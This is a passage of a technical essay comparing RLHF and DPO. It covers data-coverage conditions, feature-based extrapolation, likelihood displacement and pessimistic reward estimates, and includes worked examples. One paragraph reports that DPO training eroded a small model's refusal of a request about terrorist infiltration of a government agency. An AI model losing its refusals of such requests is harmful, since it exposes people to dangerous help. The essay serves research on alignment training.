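In this example, RLHF has no advantage over DPO when β is below about 0.29. The KL ball then contains every policy, including one that always gives the third response, and the cap exceeds the largest density ratio any policy can have.

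The loss appears in J itself as well as in looser bounds. Suppose the third response is missing from the data, and the reward model rates the three responses 0, −1 and 1. The difference between the first two is correct, but the third is overrated by 2 relative to them. At β = 1, RLHF with this reward model gives the third response only 0.4% of the time, and J drops from 0.620 to 0.616. At β = 0.1, it gives the third response 97.8% of the time, and J is about −0.64, compared with 0.5 for the reference policy and 0.93 for the optimal policy.

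For language, the cap is far smaller than the global coefficient, which is 10^94 or more for texts of 20 tokens. But at β = 0.05, the value Song and colleagues used in their experiments, and with a reward bound of 1, C√ε falls below 1 only if ε is below about 10^(−35). No dataset of human judgments could achieve an ε that small, so the theorem gives no meaningful guarantee for real training runs at such a β. It is still useful for understanding which quantities matter.

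The dependence on β also helps explain why Huang and colleagues, in their paper on KL-regularization, group RLHF and DPO together. They cite earlier work in which the performance of both PPO and DPO scales with global coverage when the policies have a simple linear form. Huang and colleagues judge a policy only by its expected reward, which a large β limits because the penalty keeps the policy from moving far enough toward the best responses. RLHF therefore generally needs a small β to do well on this measure, and as β falls, KL-ball coverage becomes global coverage.

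When developers reuse pairs that another model wrote, the cap still bounds only how far RLHF moves from the reference policy. The density ratio that matters is then between the trained policy and the model that wrote the data. It equals the ratio of trained policy to reference policy multiplied by the ratio of reference policy to data source. Bounded rewards control only the first of these, so the data must also cover the reference policy.

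### Is the comparison fair to DPO?

Theorem 4.2 assumes that RLHF has a bounded reward model and optimizes exactly. RLHF's advantage comes mainly from the bound, since a DPO policy is always the exact solution for its own implicit reward. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO without the bound. If the learned reward of the uncovered response went to infinity, RLHF would move all its probability to that response and the reverse KL would be unbounded. They call this scenario unrealistic because a neural network would have to output an unbounded value.

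When the missing response is merely rare, RLHF can produce the drifted policy without a near-infinite reward. If a reward model assigns the three responses in the running example rewards of 1, 0 and 9.7, that policy is the exact RLHF solution at β = 1.

Theorem 4.2 also applies to DPO if DPO chooses only among the policies π_ref · exp(r̂/β)/Z generated by any set of candidate rewards r̂ between −R′ and R′. For each of these policies, the difference between the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt equals the difference between their candidate rewards, because Z cancels. The policy's DPO loss therefore equals the candidate's reward loss on every pair, so on any dataset the best-fitting reward generates the best-fitting policy. RLHF's second step turns that reward into the same policy that DPO finds.

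If several policies tie, the same policies tie under both methods. When the third response is missing from the data, DPO restricted in this way with R′ = 1 and β = 1 can still overrate it, but a policy that fits the first two responses exactly produces it at most 0.4% of the time. Unrestricted DPO could produce it 90% of the time.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a general form of this equivalence. If the reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions, and both methods optimize exactly, RLHF and DPO have the same optima regardless of coverage or the number of preference pairs. When the objective includes a reference policy, the theorem also requires the best-fitting policy overall to be in the set that DPO searches.

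This result is compatible with Theorem 4.2, which compares a bounded set of rewards with an unbounded set of policies. It shows that poor coverage harms whichever method can assign extreme rewards to responses outside the data, and in the 2024 comparison only DPO can do so. Swamy and colleagues point out that developers usually build the reward model from the same architecture as the policy, and often from the same checkpoint, so the reward model may not be the more restricted of the two. They instead look for RLHF's advantage in tasks where judging a response is simpler to learn than writing one.

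Song and colleagues anticipate the objection that they treat the two methods unequally. They reply that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards during online training, so the policy is trained only on bounded rewards, whereas no natural set of policies has bounded implicit rewards. This is a good practical argument because a reward model outputs one number per response, and clipping that number enforces the bound on every possible response, including unseen ones. DPO's implicit reward is β times a sum of log-ratios, one for each token. Even if no token had a log-ratio above 0.1, the sum for a 500-token response could reach 50. To enforce a bound on whole responses, developers would have to constrain the network's behavior on texts that never appear in training.

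Developers have to center the learned rewards before clipping them, because preference data don't determine the rewards' absolute level. If the rewards were 11, 10 and 10, clipping them at 1 would make all three equal and erase the preference. Clipping also protects only to the extent that the bound is small relative to β, as the case with β = 0.1 showed.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) limits the policies directly by assuming bounded density ratios, and notes that analyses of RLHF often do the same. A limit of 7.4 on every density ratio for DPO's policies would exclude the drifted policy, whose ratio is 900, and the argument behind Theorem 4.1 would hold with 7.4 in place of 1,000. But ordinary DPO training doesn't enforce such a limit, so an analysis of DPO would have to assume that the trained policy stays within it.

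### What online sampling contributes

Song and colleagues attribute the separation both to how each method models the reward and to whether it regularizes with online or offline samples. The proofs let us consider these two differences separately. Theorem 4.2 concerns the exact maximizer of Ĵ, however we find it. With three responses, we can compute that policy from the closed form without sampling, and the same guarantee holds.

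Sampling gives no protection without a bounded reward, however. With the reward model that rates the responses 1, 0 and 9.7, samples from the drifted policy would still give the correct reverse KL, 5.9. But the policy's expected learned reward is about 8.8, so it scores 2.9 on Ĵ, far above the reference policy's 0.5. RLHF would therefore accept the drifted policy despite applying the full penalty.

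Developers can't compute the closed-form solution for a real language model, so they search for the maximizer and estimate the penalty from online samples as they go. Swamy and colleagues stress that these samples cannot create new information about human preferences. The samples do show where the policy has moved its probability, and hybrid preference optimization adds this measurement to DPO.

The looser KL-ball condition has a practical advantage over the direct cap because PPO and similar algorithms only approximately maximize the learned objective. The cap of 7.4 comes from the closed form for the exact maximum, so a policy that training has not fully optimized can exceed it. The limit on the reverse KL still holds for that policy if it scores at least as well on the learned objective as the starting model.

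## Can shared features make up for missing responses?

In most of the examples so far, each response had its own reward and probability, so comparing two responses revealed nothing about a third. A language model computes the probability of every response from the same parameters, so training on one response changes the probabilities of others. If a few shared features determine the rewards, a model can learn about responses missing from the data. The data then have to cover the directions in which the features vary rather than every response.

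### Rewards and policies built from features

Let φ(y) be a list of d numbers that describes response y. A reward is linear in these features if r(y) = w · φ(y), with the same weights w for every response. A policy is log-linear if π(y) is proportional to exp(θ · φ(y)). For a language model, the features usually come from the pretrained network with its last layer removed, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) explain in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*.

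This setting simplifies real training. It keeps the features fixed, while fine-tuning normally changes them. It also applies one softmax to whole responses. A language model applies one at every token, so its log-probability for a complete response is not simply a linear score minus a constant for the prompt.

If the reference policy is log-linear too, with parameters θ_ref, DPO's implicit reward is β(θ − θ_ref) · φ(y), up to a constant. The loss for a pair becomes

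−log σ( β(θ − θ_ref) · (φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)) ).

This is logistic regression on the difference between two lists of features, as Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) show in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*. A reward model linear in the same features gives the same regression, with w in place of β(θ − θ_ref).

### Which directions do the data have to cover?

Let e be the error in the fitted weights, so that the reward error for a response is e · φ(y). Song and colleagues state their feature version of global coverage with the matrix

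Σ = E_data[ φ(y) φ(y)ᵀ ],

which records how strongly the data vary in each direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(e · φ(y))² ≤ (eᵀ Σ e) × (φ(y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(y)).

The first factor on the right is the mean squared error over responses in the data. The second limits how much larger the error can be for the response y, as the density ratio did in the earlier bounds. The covariance condition requires the second factor, averaged over responses from π, to be finite and reasonably small for every policy π.

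For example, three responses might have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), with the first two appearing equally often in the data and the third never appearing. The second factor is 2 for each of the first two responses and 10 for the third. The third response's density ratio is infinite, but its squared reward error is at most ten times the average squared error on the data.

However, this matrix can give the wrong answer for preference pairs. If the features are instead (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), again with data on only the first two, the second factor is 2, 2 and 4, so coverage looks excellent. But comparisons between the first two responses determine only the difference between the two weights, while the third response's advantage over the first equals the second weight. This creates the same tie that caused the failures without features, because adding the same number to both weights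 leaves the DPO loss unchanged but can move nearly all the probability to the third response.

The relevant matrix is the one that Zhu and colleagues build from feature differences:

Σ_pairs = average of (φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)) (φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻))ᵀ over the pairs.

With features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), this matrix covers only one direction, but that is enough because the step from the second response to the third is the same as the step from the first to the second. Any error in the estimated gap between the first two responses therefore doubles in the gap between the first and the third, but it cannot grow further.

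Zhu and colleagues prove that the error in the fitted weights, measured with this matrix, shrinks roughly like √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons. The number of possible responses does not appear. This bound needs no coverage assumption, because the matrix gives no weight to directions that the data miss. Coverage matters only when a policy's performance depends on those directions. They measure it for a single policy, usually the best one, by

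‖ (Σ_pairs + λI)^(−1/2) (E_π[φ(y)] − v) ‖,

where λ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse finite and v is a reference vector. A small value means that the data cover the policy's average features well. (Their guarantee for the trained policy also requires a pessimistic estimate of the reward.)

The reference vector v is needed because preference data measure only differences between responses. In their example, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), which differ only in the second number. With v = 0, the coefficient for the first response grows without limit as λ shrinks, even though the data compare the two responses directly. Setting v to the second response's features keeps the coefficient at or below 1. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

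If each response has its own feature, responses share no features. The matrix then describes a graph in which responses are points and comparisons are the links between them. If the graph is connected, the weights are identifiable up to a common shift. A response that appears in no comparison has no links, so the data cannot determine its reward.

Zhou and colleagues instead measure coverage with a policy's relative condition number. For each direction w, they take the average squared difference in w · φ(y) between two responses drawn from the policy and divide it by the same average for the reference policy. The relative condition number is the largest ratio over all directions. If 1,001 responses have features evenly spaced from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the reference policy is uniform, the global coverage coefficient is 1,001, but the relative condition number is at most about 3 for any policy.

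Their bound for DPO grows with the square root of the largest such number over all policies in the log-linear class. They add that Song and colleagues have shown that this kind of dependence is necessary. That claim is too strong for log-linear policies, because the counterexample depends on giving a response zero probability, which log-linear policies never do.

Some assumptions require more coverage than is needed to compare policies. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) requires the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix to exceed a positive number, so the data must vary in every direction. Zhou and colleagues use a similar condition on feature differences for some of their results. When each response has its own feature, a matrix of differences cannot meet this condition. Raising every reward equally changes no comparison, so that direction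 always has an eigenvalue of zero, but it also has no effect on how one policy performs relative to another.

Developers can also choose which pairs to label. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, propose generating many responses per prompt and paying people to judge only the most informative pairs. For DPO, they prove matching upper and lower bounds on the trained policy's shortfall in J, and the choice of pairs affects both bounds through a single information matrix. In experiments that included film-review and dialogue datasets, their selection method used labels more efficiently than common alternatives.

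Two responses with similar features can be a more informative pair than the two whose features differ most. In logistic regression, the information from a comparison is the squared feature difference multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one response wins. If three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and each has a reward 0.5 higher than the one before, comparing the first and third gives over three times as much information as comparing the first and second. If each reward is 4.5 higher instead, comparing the first and third gives less than a twentieth as much, because the third response almost always wins.

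### How DPO can find a better response outside the data

Song and colleagues use these three responses in their Example 6.1. The reference policy gives each a probability of one-third, and the data compare only the first two. They conclude that both DPO and RLHF will raise the probability of the unseen third response and lower the other two.

The published reward weights do not support this conclusion. Both the preprint and the conference version give the weights as (10, 1), which makes the rewards 10, 5.5 and 1. The unseen response is then the worst, and training correctly makes it less likely. Swapping the weights to (1, 10) fixes the example. The table shows the policy DPO learns from unlimited comparisons of the first two responses with β = 1, along with a third case in which the true reward is not linear in the features.

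| True rewards | Policy after DPO | Expected reward before | Expected reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5.5, 1 (weights as printed) | (0.989, 0.011, 0.0001) | 5.5 | 9.95 |
| 1, 5.5, 10 (weights swapped) | (0.0001, 0.011, 0.989) | 5.5 | 9.95 |
| 1, 5.5, 1 (not linear) | (0.0001, 0.011, 0.989) | 2.5 | 1.05 |

With the swapped weights, the second response beats the first 98.9% of the time. DPO infers that the second response's reward is 4.5 higher than the first's, and the shared features imply that the third's is another 4.5 higher than the second's. The third response's probability therefore rises from 0.333 to 0.989, while the second's falls from 0.333 to 0.011 even though it wins nearly every comparison.

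No value of β would prevent this fall. The second response's features are the average of the other two responses' features, so its probability in any log-linear policy is the geometric mean of theirs. A geometric mean cannot exceed the ordinary average, so the second response's probability is at most one-third.

In the last row of the table, the first two responses have the same rewards as in the row above, so the comparisons look the same and DPO returns the same policy. But the unseen response is now as bad as the first, and the policy is much worse than the reference. Extrapolation to an unseen response works only if the features predict its reward as well as they predict the rewards in the data, and comparisons among the seen responses cannot fully test this.

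### Two simulations

Song and colleagues tested extrapolation on 100 artificial responses with 16 features each. For 99 of the responses, they drew the features at random and scaled them so that their absolute values summed to 1. The last response had a 1 for the first feature and zeros for the rest. The reward weight was 5 for the first feature and random, between −2 and 2, for the others, so the last response had the highest reward. They generated 10,000 preference pairs from the first 50 responses only, after checking that the features of those 50 spanned all 16 dimensions.

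Both DPO and RLHF raised the probability of the best response, which was absent from the data, while the average log-probability of a random sample of preferred responses fell. This result agrees with the corrected example, but the simulation guarantees the assumption that extrapolation depends on, because the true reward was exactly linear in features available to both methods.

For comparison, they simulated 500 responses without shared features. The data covered half of the responses, and DPO raised the average probability of the other half. Because they drew each reward independently between −10 and 10, no method could have told the good unseen responses from the bad ones.

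The rise in the unseen responses' probability is harder to explain. Plain gradient descent on separate logits moves the two logits in a pair by equal and opposite amounts. Because the exponential function is convex, the total weight of the seen responses can only grow from a uniform start, so the unseen responses should lose probability. The reported rise must come from a different starting policy, optimizer or way of computing probabilities. The policy formula printed for the simulation with features leaves out the exponentials. This may be a misprint, but without exponentials, training would tend to move probability toward the unseen responses. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how often a softmax policy would drift toward unseen responses.

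### Why the probability of preferred responses falls

Many researchers have seen DPO reduce the probability of preferred responses in real models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists 11 papers reporting that the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response tend to fall toward zero. The DPO loss permits this effect, usually called likelihood displacement, because the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's can rise while both fall.

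One explanation assumes that supervised fine-tuning has made the reference policy match the distribution of preferred responses. The average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those responses is then the negative of the forward KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. Any policy that differs from the reference must therefore lower the average log-probability of preferred responses. Song and colleagues object that it is more realistic to assume that both responses in a pair come from the reference policy. Under that assumption, the same calculation shows only that the average log-probability over preferred and rejected responses together must fall, so the average for preferred responses alone could still rise.

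Shared features offer another explanation. For a log-linear policy, a gradient step on one pair moves θ in the direction φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻), so the logit of any response y changes in proportion to

φ(y) · (φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)).

In the corrected example, when the second response beats the first, this quantity is −½ for the first response, 0 for the second and +½ for the third. The logit of the second, preferred response stays constant, but its probability falls because the logit of the third, unseen response keeps rising. In general, a preferred response's logit falls if φ(y⁺) · φ(y⁻) is larger than φ(y⁺) · φ(y⁺), which can happen when the two responses have very similar features.

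Some evidence from language models supports this mechanism. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured the effect of single DPO steps on 64 prompts. Training on one pair made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and hardly affected unrelated responses. It also made responses similar in meaning to the preferred one more likely. When the model trained on many pairs, updates from one pair interfered with related responses in other pairs. The paper suggests that this interference may cause displacement.

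*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work that links displacement to pairs whose two responses are similar by the model's measures. Razin and colleagues scored this similarity using the model's hidden embeddings. Removing pairs with problematic scores could reduce displacement more than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that DPO may also shift probability to outputs that are not preferred, particularly those that began with high probability. This fits how a softmax works. Raising a logit multiplies the existing probability, so the same increase adds more probability to a common response than to a rare one.

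Song and colleagues consider the fall in the probability of preferred responses desirable when it lets the model reach better responses outside the data. This is true of the corrected example, but Razin and colleagues found a harmful case in Gemma-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. The model at first refused to give steps by which a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency. After DPO training moved probability away from refusals, it could comply.

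The probability of preferred responses therefore cannot show whether training is going well. It falls by the same amount in the table's last two rows, but expected reward rises in one and drops in the other. Developers therefore have to sample from the trained policy and judge the responses that gained probability.

### When the features are too simple

Even data on every response doesn't help if the features can't express the true reward. In the table's last case, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 1. Even if we add comparisons between the second and third responses, a log-linear policy on these features can only favor one end of the line or the other, so DPO never learns to favor the best response, which is in the middle. DPO favors the third response if most comparisons are between the first and second, and the first if most are between the second and third. With equal numbers of both, the best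 fit is no change, so DPO returns the reference policy.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that a similar failure can make a policy worse than its starting point. Its example has three responses and a policy with one adjustable parameter. DPO can reverse the preference order and reduce expected reward, depending on how often each pair appears in the data.

Using a larger class of reward models sometimes avoids the problem. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a log-linear example in which DPO learns a constant reward and returns the uniform reference policy, regardless of the true reward and β. RLHF with a larger class of reward models finds a strictly better policy in the same example. But a larger class would not help with the three responses on a line, because no log-linear policy on those features can give the middle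 response more than one-third of the probability.

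## Is it enough to cover only the best policy?

The theorem for KL-penalized RLHF requires the data to cover every policy in a KL ball, although developers want only the optimal one. Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage, which bounds only the optimal policy's density ratio, is not enough for RLHF, because a policy with a small reverse KL can still have a very large density ratio. They leave the proof to future work.

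A response y contributes π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to the reverse KL. Suppose the trained policy gives some response 5% of the time, which is 22,000 times as often as the reference policy does. The log of that ratio is about 10, so the response adds only 0.5 to the KL. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the density ratio, while the possible error in the learned reward grows much faster. A policy can therefore incur only a small penalty for moving to the responses whose rewards are most uncertain given the data.

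Later work supports the conjecture when β is small. It also contains several positive results, which use a different target, a fixed β or a more cautious estimate of the reward.

### Pessimistic reward estimates

Pessimism scores a policy lower where the data leave its reward uncertain. Suppose a method gives each policy a score L(π) that, with high probability, is never above the policy's true value V(π) and never more than 2b(π) below it. The number b(π) is large when the data say little about the responses that π gives. If π̂ is the policy with the highest score, then for any comparison policy π

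V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π) ≥ V(π) − 2b(π).

The result depends on uncertainty about the comparison policy, not on uncertainty about π̂. A method that simply picks the policy with the highest estimated value lacks this protection, because that policy may be the one whose value it overestimates most.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao applied this idea to rewards that are linear in fixed features. They prove that maximizing the maximum-likelihood reward can fail even when coverage is good enough for a pessimistic version to succeed. The pessimistic version scores a policy by its fitted reward minus a multiple of their coverage coefficient, which is small when the comparisons cover the policy's average features well. Huang and colleagues restate the guarantee in their paper on KL-regularization: the shortfall in expected reward relative to a comparison policy is at most of order √(poly(C, d)/n), where C is the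 comparison policy's largest density ratio, d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and poly(C, d) is some polynomial in C and d. The guarantee holds for all comparison policies simultaneously.

Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend pessimism to general classes of reward functions. Their method keeps every candidate reward that explains the recorded choices nearly as well as the best one does. It then scores each policy by the least favorable of these candidates and picks the policy with the highest score. Single-policy coverage is enough for this method, but it requires searching over policies and, for each policy, over all the plausible reward functions. Nobody knows how to do this efficiently with neural networks, and Song and colleagues call the method computationally intractable and hard to scale to language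 models.

So single-policy coverage can be enough for some method. The conjecture concerns whether it is also enough when using a KL penalty, which takes far less computation.

### Two reward models that fit equally well

Huang and colleagues constructed an example with one prompt and four responses in which covering only the best policy is not enough. With n comparisons, two of the responses each have probability 1/(2n) under the reference policy. Only two reward models are available, and one of them is correct. The table gives the values for n = 10.

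| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Reward in the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Common bad | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Ten comparisons contain 20 responses, so the probability that neither rare response appears in the data is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. (The published proof counts one draw per comparison instead of two, but its lower bound of 0.06 still holds for every n ≥ 2.) When both rare responses are missing, the two models agree on every response in the data, so they fit it equally well and maximum likelihood may pick either.

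If it picks the wrong one, the KL-regularized policy follows from the closed form. At β = 0.2, the safe response has weight 0.5 · e^2.5 ≈ 6.09, the rare bad response has weight 0.05 · e^5 ≈ 7.42, and the other two have a combined weight of 0.45. The rare bad response therefore has probability 7.42 / 13.96 ≈ 0.53.

The next table shows how the outcome depends on β. Regret is the amount by which the policy's expected true reward falls below 0.5, the reward for always giving the safe response. The last column gives the regret when a pessimist assigns each response the lower of its two possible rewards (0.5, 0, 0 and 0).

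| β | Probability of safe response | Probability of rare bad response | Regret | Regret with pessimistic rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.003 |

The policy that always gives the safe response has a density ratio of only 2, so a method with a single-policy guarantee must come close to it as n grows. A method with pessimistic rewards can do this because it can lower β without favoring a response that never appears in the data. With the wrong reward model, the regret at n = 10 is at least 0.16 for every choice of β.

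The policy switches to the rare bad response when β is below 1/(2 log n), which is 0.217 at n = 10. Under the wrong model, that response scores 0.5 higher than the safe one. But always giving it incurs a KL penalty of β log(2n), compared with β log 2 for always giving the safe response. The policy therefore switches when 0.5 exceeds the difference, β log n.

Exact RLHF fails in the same way on the example that Huang and colleagues present as a failure of DPO. They let DPO choose only between the two policies that the reward models generate, and it then returns the same policy as exact RLHF. Bounding the rewards would not prevent the failure, since they already lie between 0 and 1.

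The example is also consistent with the KL-ball theorem. At β = 0.1, the ball has a radius of 20 and includes the policy that always gives the rare bad response. The KL-ball coefficient is therefore 20, so the theorem's bound is weak.

### Does a better choice of β help?

In the one-prompt example, setting β = 1/log n, just above the problematic range, makes the regret shrink roughly like 1/√n even with the wrong reward model. At n = 10,000, the regret is about 0.01. Proposition A.1 rules out this fix by adding a second, equally common prompt on which a large β increases regret.

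On the added prompt, both reward models correctly give the safe response a small reward, ζ = log 2/(2 log n), and the other responses zero. If β is at least 1/(2 log n), then exp(ζ/β) is at most 2. The safe response starts with a probability of one half, so the closed form can raise it to at most two thirds. The policy therefore loses at least a third of ζ on this prompt. If β is at or below that threshold, the policy loses a constant amount on the original prompt.

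The proposition concludes that, with probability at least 0.06, the regret is at least 1/16 for β up to the threshold and at least log 2/(16 log n) above it. The comparison policy still has a density ratio of 2. (Formally, the proposition covers DPO with an added supervised fine-tuning loss of any weight. Setting the weight to zero gives ordinary DPO.)

Regret of order 1/log n shrinks very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only halves it, while regret of order 1/√n would fall by a factor of about 32. Huang and colleagues show that their offline method, chi-squared preference optimization, achieves the faster rate on the same problem.

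The result has two limits. First, it depends on an unlucky choice between tied reward models. If a fair coin broke the tie in the one-prompt example, a small β would lead to the rare good response as often as to the rare bad one, and the average reward would be close to the safe response's 0.5. The example therefore rules out a high-probability guarantee but is little evidence about the average. Second, Song and colleagues asked about coverage of the optimal policy, and the safe response is not the best one. The policy that always gives the rare good response has a density ratio of 20, and no method could identify that response from data in which neither rare response appears.

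RLHF can produce a worse policy than the one it started from, even when the best policy is perfectly covered. Suppose every response has a true reward of 0. The reference policy then maximizes J, and its density ratio is exactly 1, the best coverage possible. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except for one response, which has a reference probability of 1 in 20,000 and a learned reward of 1. At β = 0.1, RLHF multiplies that response's weight by e^10, or about 22,000, and the resulting policy gives it 52% of the time. J falls from 0 to −0.45.

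The mean squared error of this reward model over reference responses is 0.00005. If the KL-ball theorem held with the optimal policy's coefficient in place of the KL-ball coefficient, its bound C√ε would be about 0.007, up to a constant factor. No constant factor can make the bound hold, because a smaller β and a rarer response can make the mismatch arbitrarily large. A fitted reward model could plausibly make such an error, since 10,000 comparisons have a 37% chance of not including the response.

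The conjecture is therefore right in the sense that no bound based only on single-policy coverage and reward error can hold for RLHF at every β. But the damage is limited at a fixed β, where the same response with a reference probability of 1 in 20 million would receive only about 0.1% of the probability.

### Pessimism when the target is reward minus KL

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest positive result. In a contextual bandit, the policy receives a prompt, gives one response, and earns a reward for it. Zhao and colleagues mainly study data with noisy numerical rewards, but they also extend their methods to pairwise preferences and obtain similar rates. They judge a policy by J at a given β, so a policy succeeds if it comes close to the optimal KL-regularized policy, even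 if another policy would earn more reward.

Their method fits a reward function by least squares, lowers each response's estimated reward by an amount that reflects its uncertainty, and puts the lowered rewards into the usual closed form. To measure uncertainty, they compare pairs of candidate reward functions g and h:

D²(x, y) = the largest value of (g(x, y) − h(x, y))² / E_ref[(g − h)²].

D² is large when two functions can nearly agree on the reference data and still differ sharply on y. The deduction from the reward is proportional to D. The coverage condition requires D²_opt, the average of D² over responses from the optimal policy, to be finite.

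When each response has its own unrelated reward, a response's D² is one over its reference probability. In the running example, the three responses have D² values of about 2, 2 and 1,000. At β = 1 the optimal policy almost never gives the third response, so D²_opt is only about 2.5.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε, their method comes within ε of the optimal J with a number of samples of order

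D²_opt · log N / (β ε),

apart from logarithmic factors. N is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole reward class closely. The dependence on 1/ε is notable because learning to maximize reward alone normally takes a number of samples of order 1/ε², so halving the shortfall takes four times the data. Here it takes only twice as much.

The faster rate comes from the curvature of J. The policy that maximizes J changes smoothly as the reward changes, and J is flat near its maximum, so a small reward error costs an amount proportional to its square. In their Lemma 2.14,

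J(π_opt) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E_mid[(r − r̂)²].

The average is over responses from an intermediate policy, the KL-optimal policy for some reward between r and r̂. Without pessimism, this policy may favor responses that r̂ scores too high, so the data must cover policies other than the optimal one.

With pessimism, r̂ is never above r. As the reward moves from r toward r̂, the policy gives less probability to the responses that r̂ underrates most, so the average squared error cannot rise. The error is therefore largest under the optimal policy, so the bound still holds with that policy in place of the intermediate one. If the root-mean-square error under the optimal policy is 0.1 and β is 0.2, the shortfall is at most 0.05, and halving the error cuts this bound to a quarter.

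Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for all algorithms. For any C between 2 and e^(1/(4β)), there is a problem in which the optimal policy's largest density ratio is at most C and every algorithm needs at least on the order of

min(1/(β ε), 1/ε²) · C · log N

samples. The theorem requires β to be below about 0.36 and ε to be small. The upper and lower bounds match in their dependence on ε and β, but they measure coverage differently. The upper bound uses D²_opt and the lower bound uses the largest density ratio, and in general neither quantity bounds the other up to a constant. Single-policy coverage is thus both sufficient and necessary for this rate, although the exact coefficient remains unsettled.

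The need for coverage depends on the penalty in the target. Zhao and colleagues obtain the 1/ε rate without a coverage condition or pessimism when a chi-squared penalty replaces the KL penalty in both the method and the target. The stronger penalty keeps the optimal policy close to the reference, so the data already cover that policy. Consistent with this, reference policies with worse coverage led to larger shortfalls at the same sample size in their simulations with a KL penalty, but the curves for the different reference policies nearly coincided under a chi-squared penalty once there were many samples.

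### How the rate changes as β shrinks

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) examines the simplest case, in which each of S prompts has A possible responses with unrelated rewards. It assumes that the optimal policy's largest density ratio is at most C. The pessimistic method averages the observed rewards for each response and subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√N(x, y), where N(x, y) is the number of times response y appears with prompt x.

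The shortfall in J is of order SAC/(βn) when β is larger than about √(SAC/n), and of order √(SAC/n) when β is smaller. Matching lower bounds show that no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. With one prompt, four responses, C = 2 and β = 0.1, the change from one rate to the other comes at about 800 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With fewer samples, the KL term adds too little curvature to help, and learning is as slow as it is for reward alone.

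The factor A shows that a problem can be hard even when the density ratio is small. Suppose the reference policy is uniform over 300 responses, of which 100 are equally good and the rest slightly worse. With a very small β, the optimal policy spreads its probability evenly over the good responses, so its largest density ratio is 3. But a learner still has to tell the good responses from the worse ones among all 300. Ji and colleagues use such cases to prove that the worst-case shortfall is of order √(300/n) rather than √(3/n), again up to logarithms.

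Language models have so many possible responses that a bound containing A is useless. Any meaningful guarantee would have to rely on structure shared among responses, as the bound with D² and log N does.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, carry out a similar analysis for the forward KL. Their target is expected reward minus β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), and the optimal policy is

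π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (λ(x) − r(x, y)),

where λ(x) is larger than every reward for the prompt and makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy concentrates less sharply than the reverse-KL one. In the running example with β = 0.1, it gives the best response about 95% of the time, compared with more than 99.99% under reverse KL.

The pessimistic method needs on the order of SAC²/(βε) samples when each response has its own reward, where C is the largest density ratio of the optimal policy for the forward-KL target. For general reward classes, it needs on the order of C · D²_opt · log N/(βε). Single-policy coverage is therefore sufficient for this target, whereas the earlier analysis of RLHF with multiple reference models required coverage of a whole forward-KL ball and had a rate of 1/ε². The new lower bound, of order SA/(βε), contains no coverage coefficient, so how strongly the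 data requirement must grow with C is still open.

The analysis also assumes that the reference policy gives every response some probability. Otherwise, the forward KL stays finite when a policy shifts probability to a response the data can never contain, and the optimal policy may be impossible to identify when β is below 1.

### Greedy policies without pessimism

Wu and colleagues, in their paper on greedy sampling, show that pessimism is not strictly necessary when the target is J. Their offline method is exact RLHF with rewards between 0 and 1, and the cap of e^(1/β) on density ratios takes the place of a coverage assumption. As Ji and colleagues report the result, the shortfall in J is of order

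e^(1/β) · log N / (β n).

This rate is as fast in n as the pessimistic one, but its constant grows exponentially with 1/β. The factor e^(1/β) is about 2.7 at β = 1, 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05.

The zero-reward example shows that the exponential factor is a real consequence of leaving out pessimism. In this example, the optimal policy has a density ratio of 1, but 10,000 comparisons at β = 0.1 are too few to stop RLHF from moving half its probability to a response absent from the data. A pessimistic method that gave that response the lower of the two plausible rewards would return the reference policy, which is optimal.

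### Why the results are compatible

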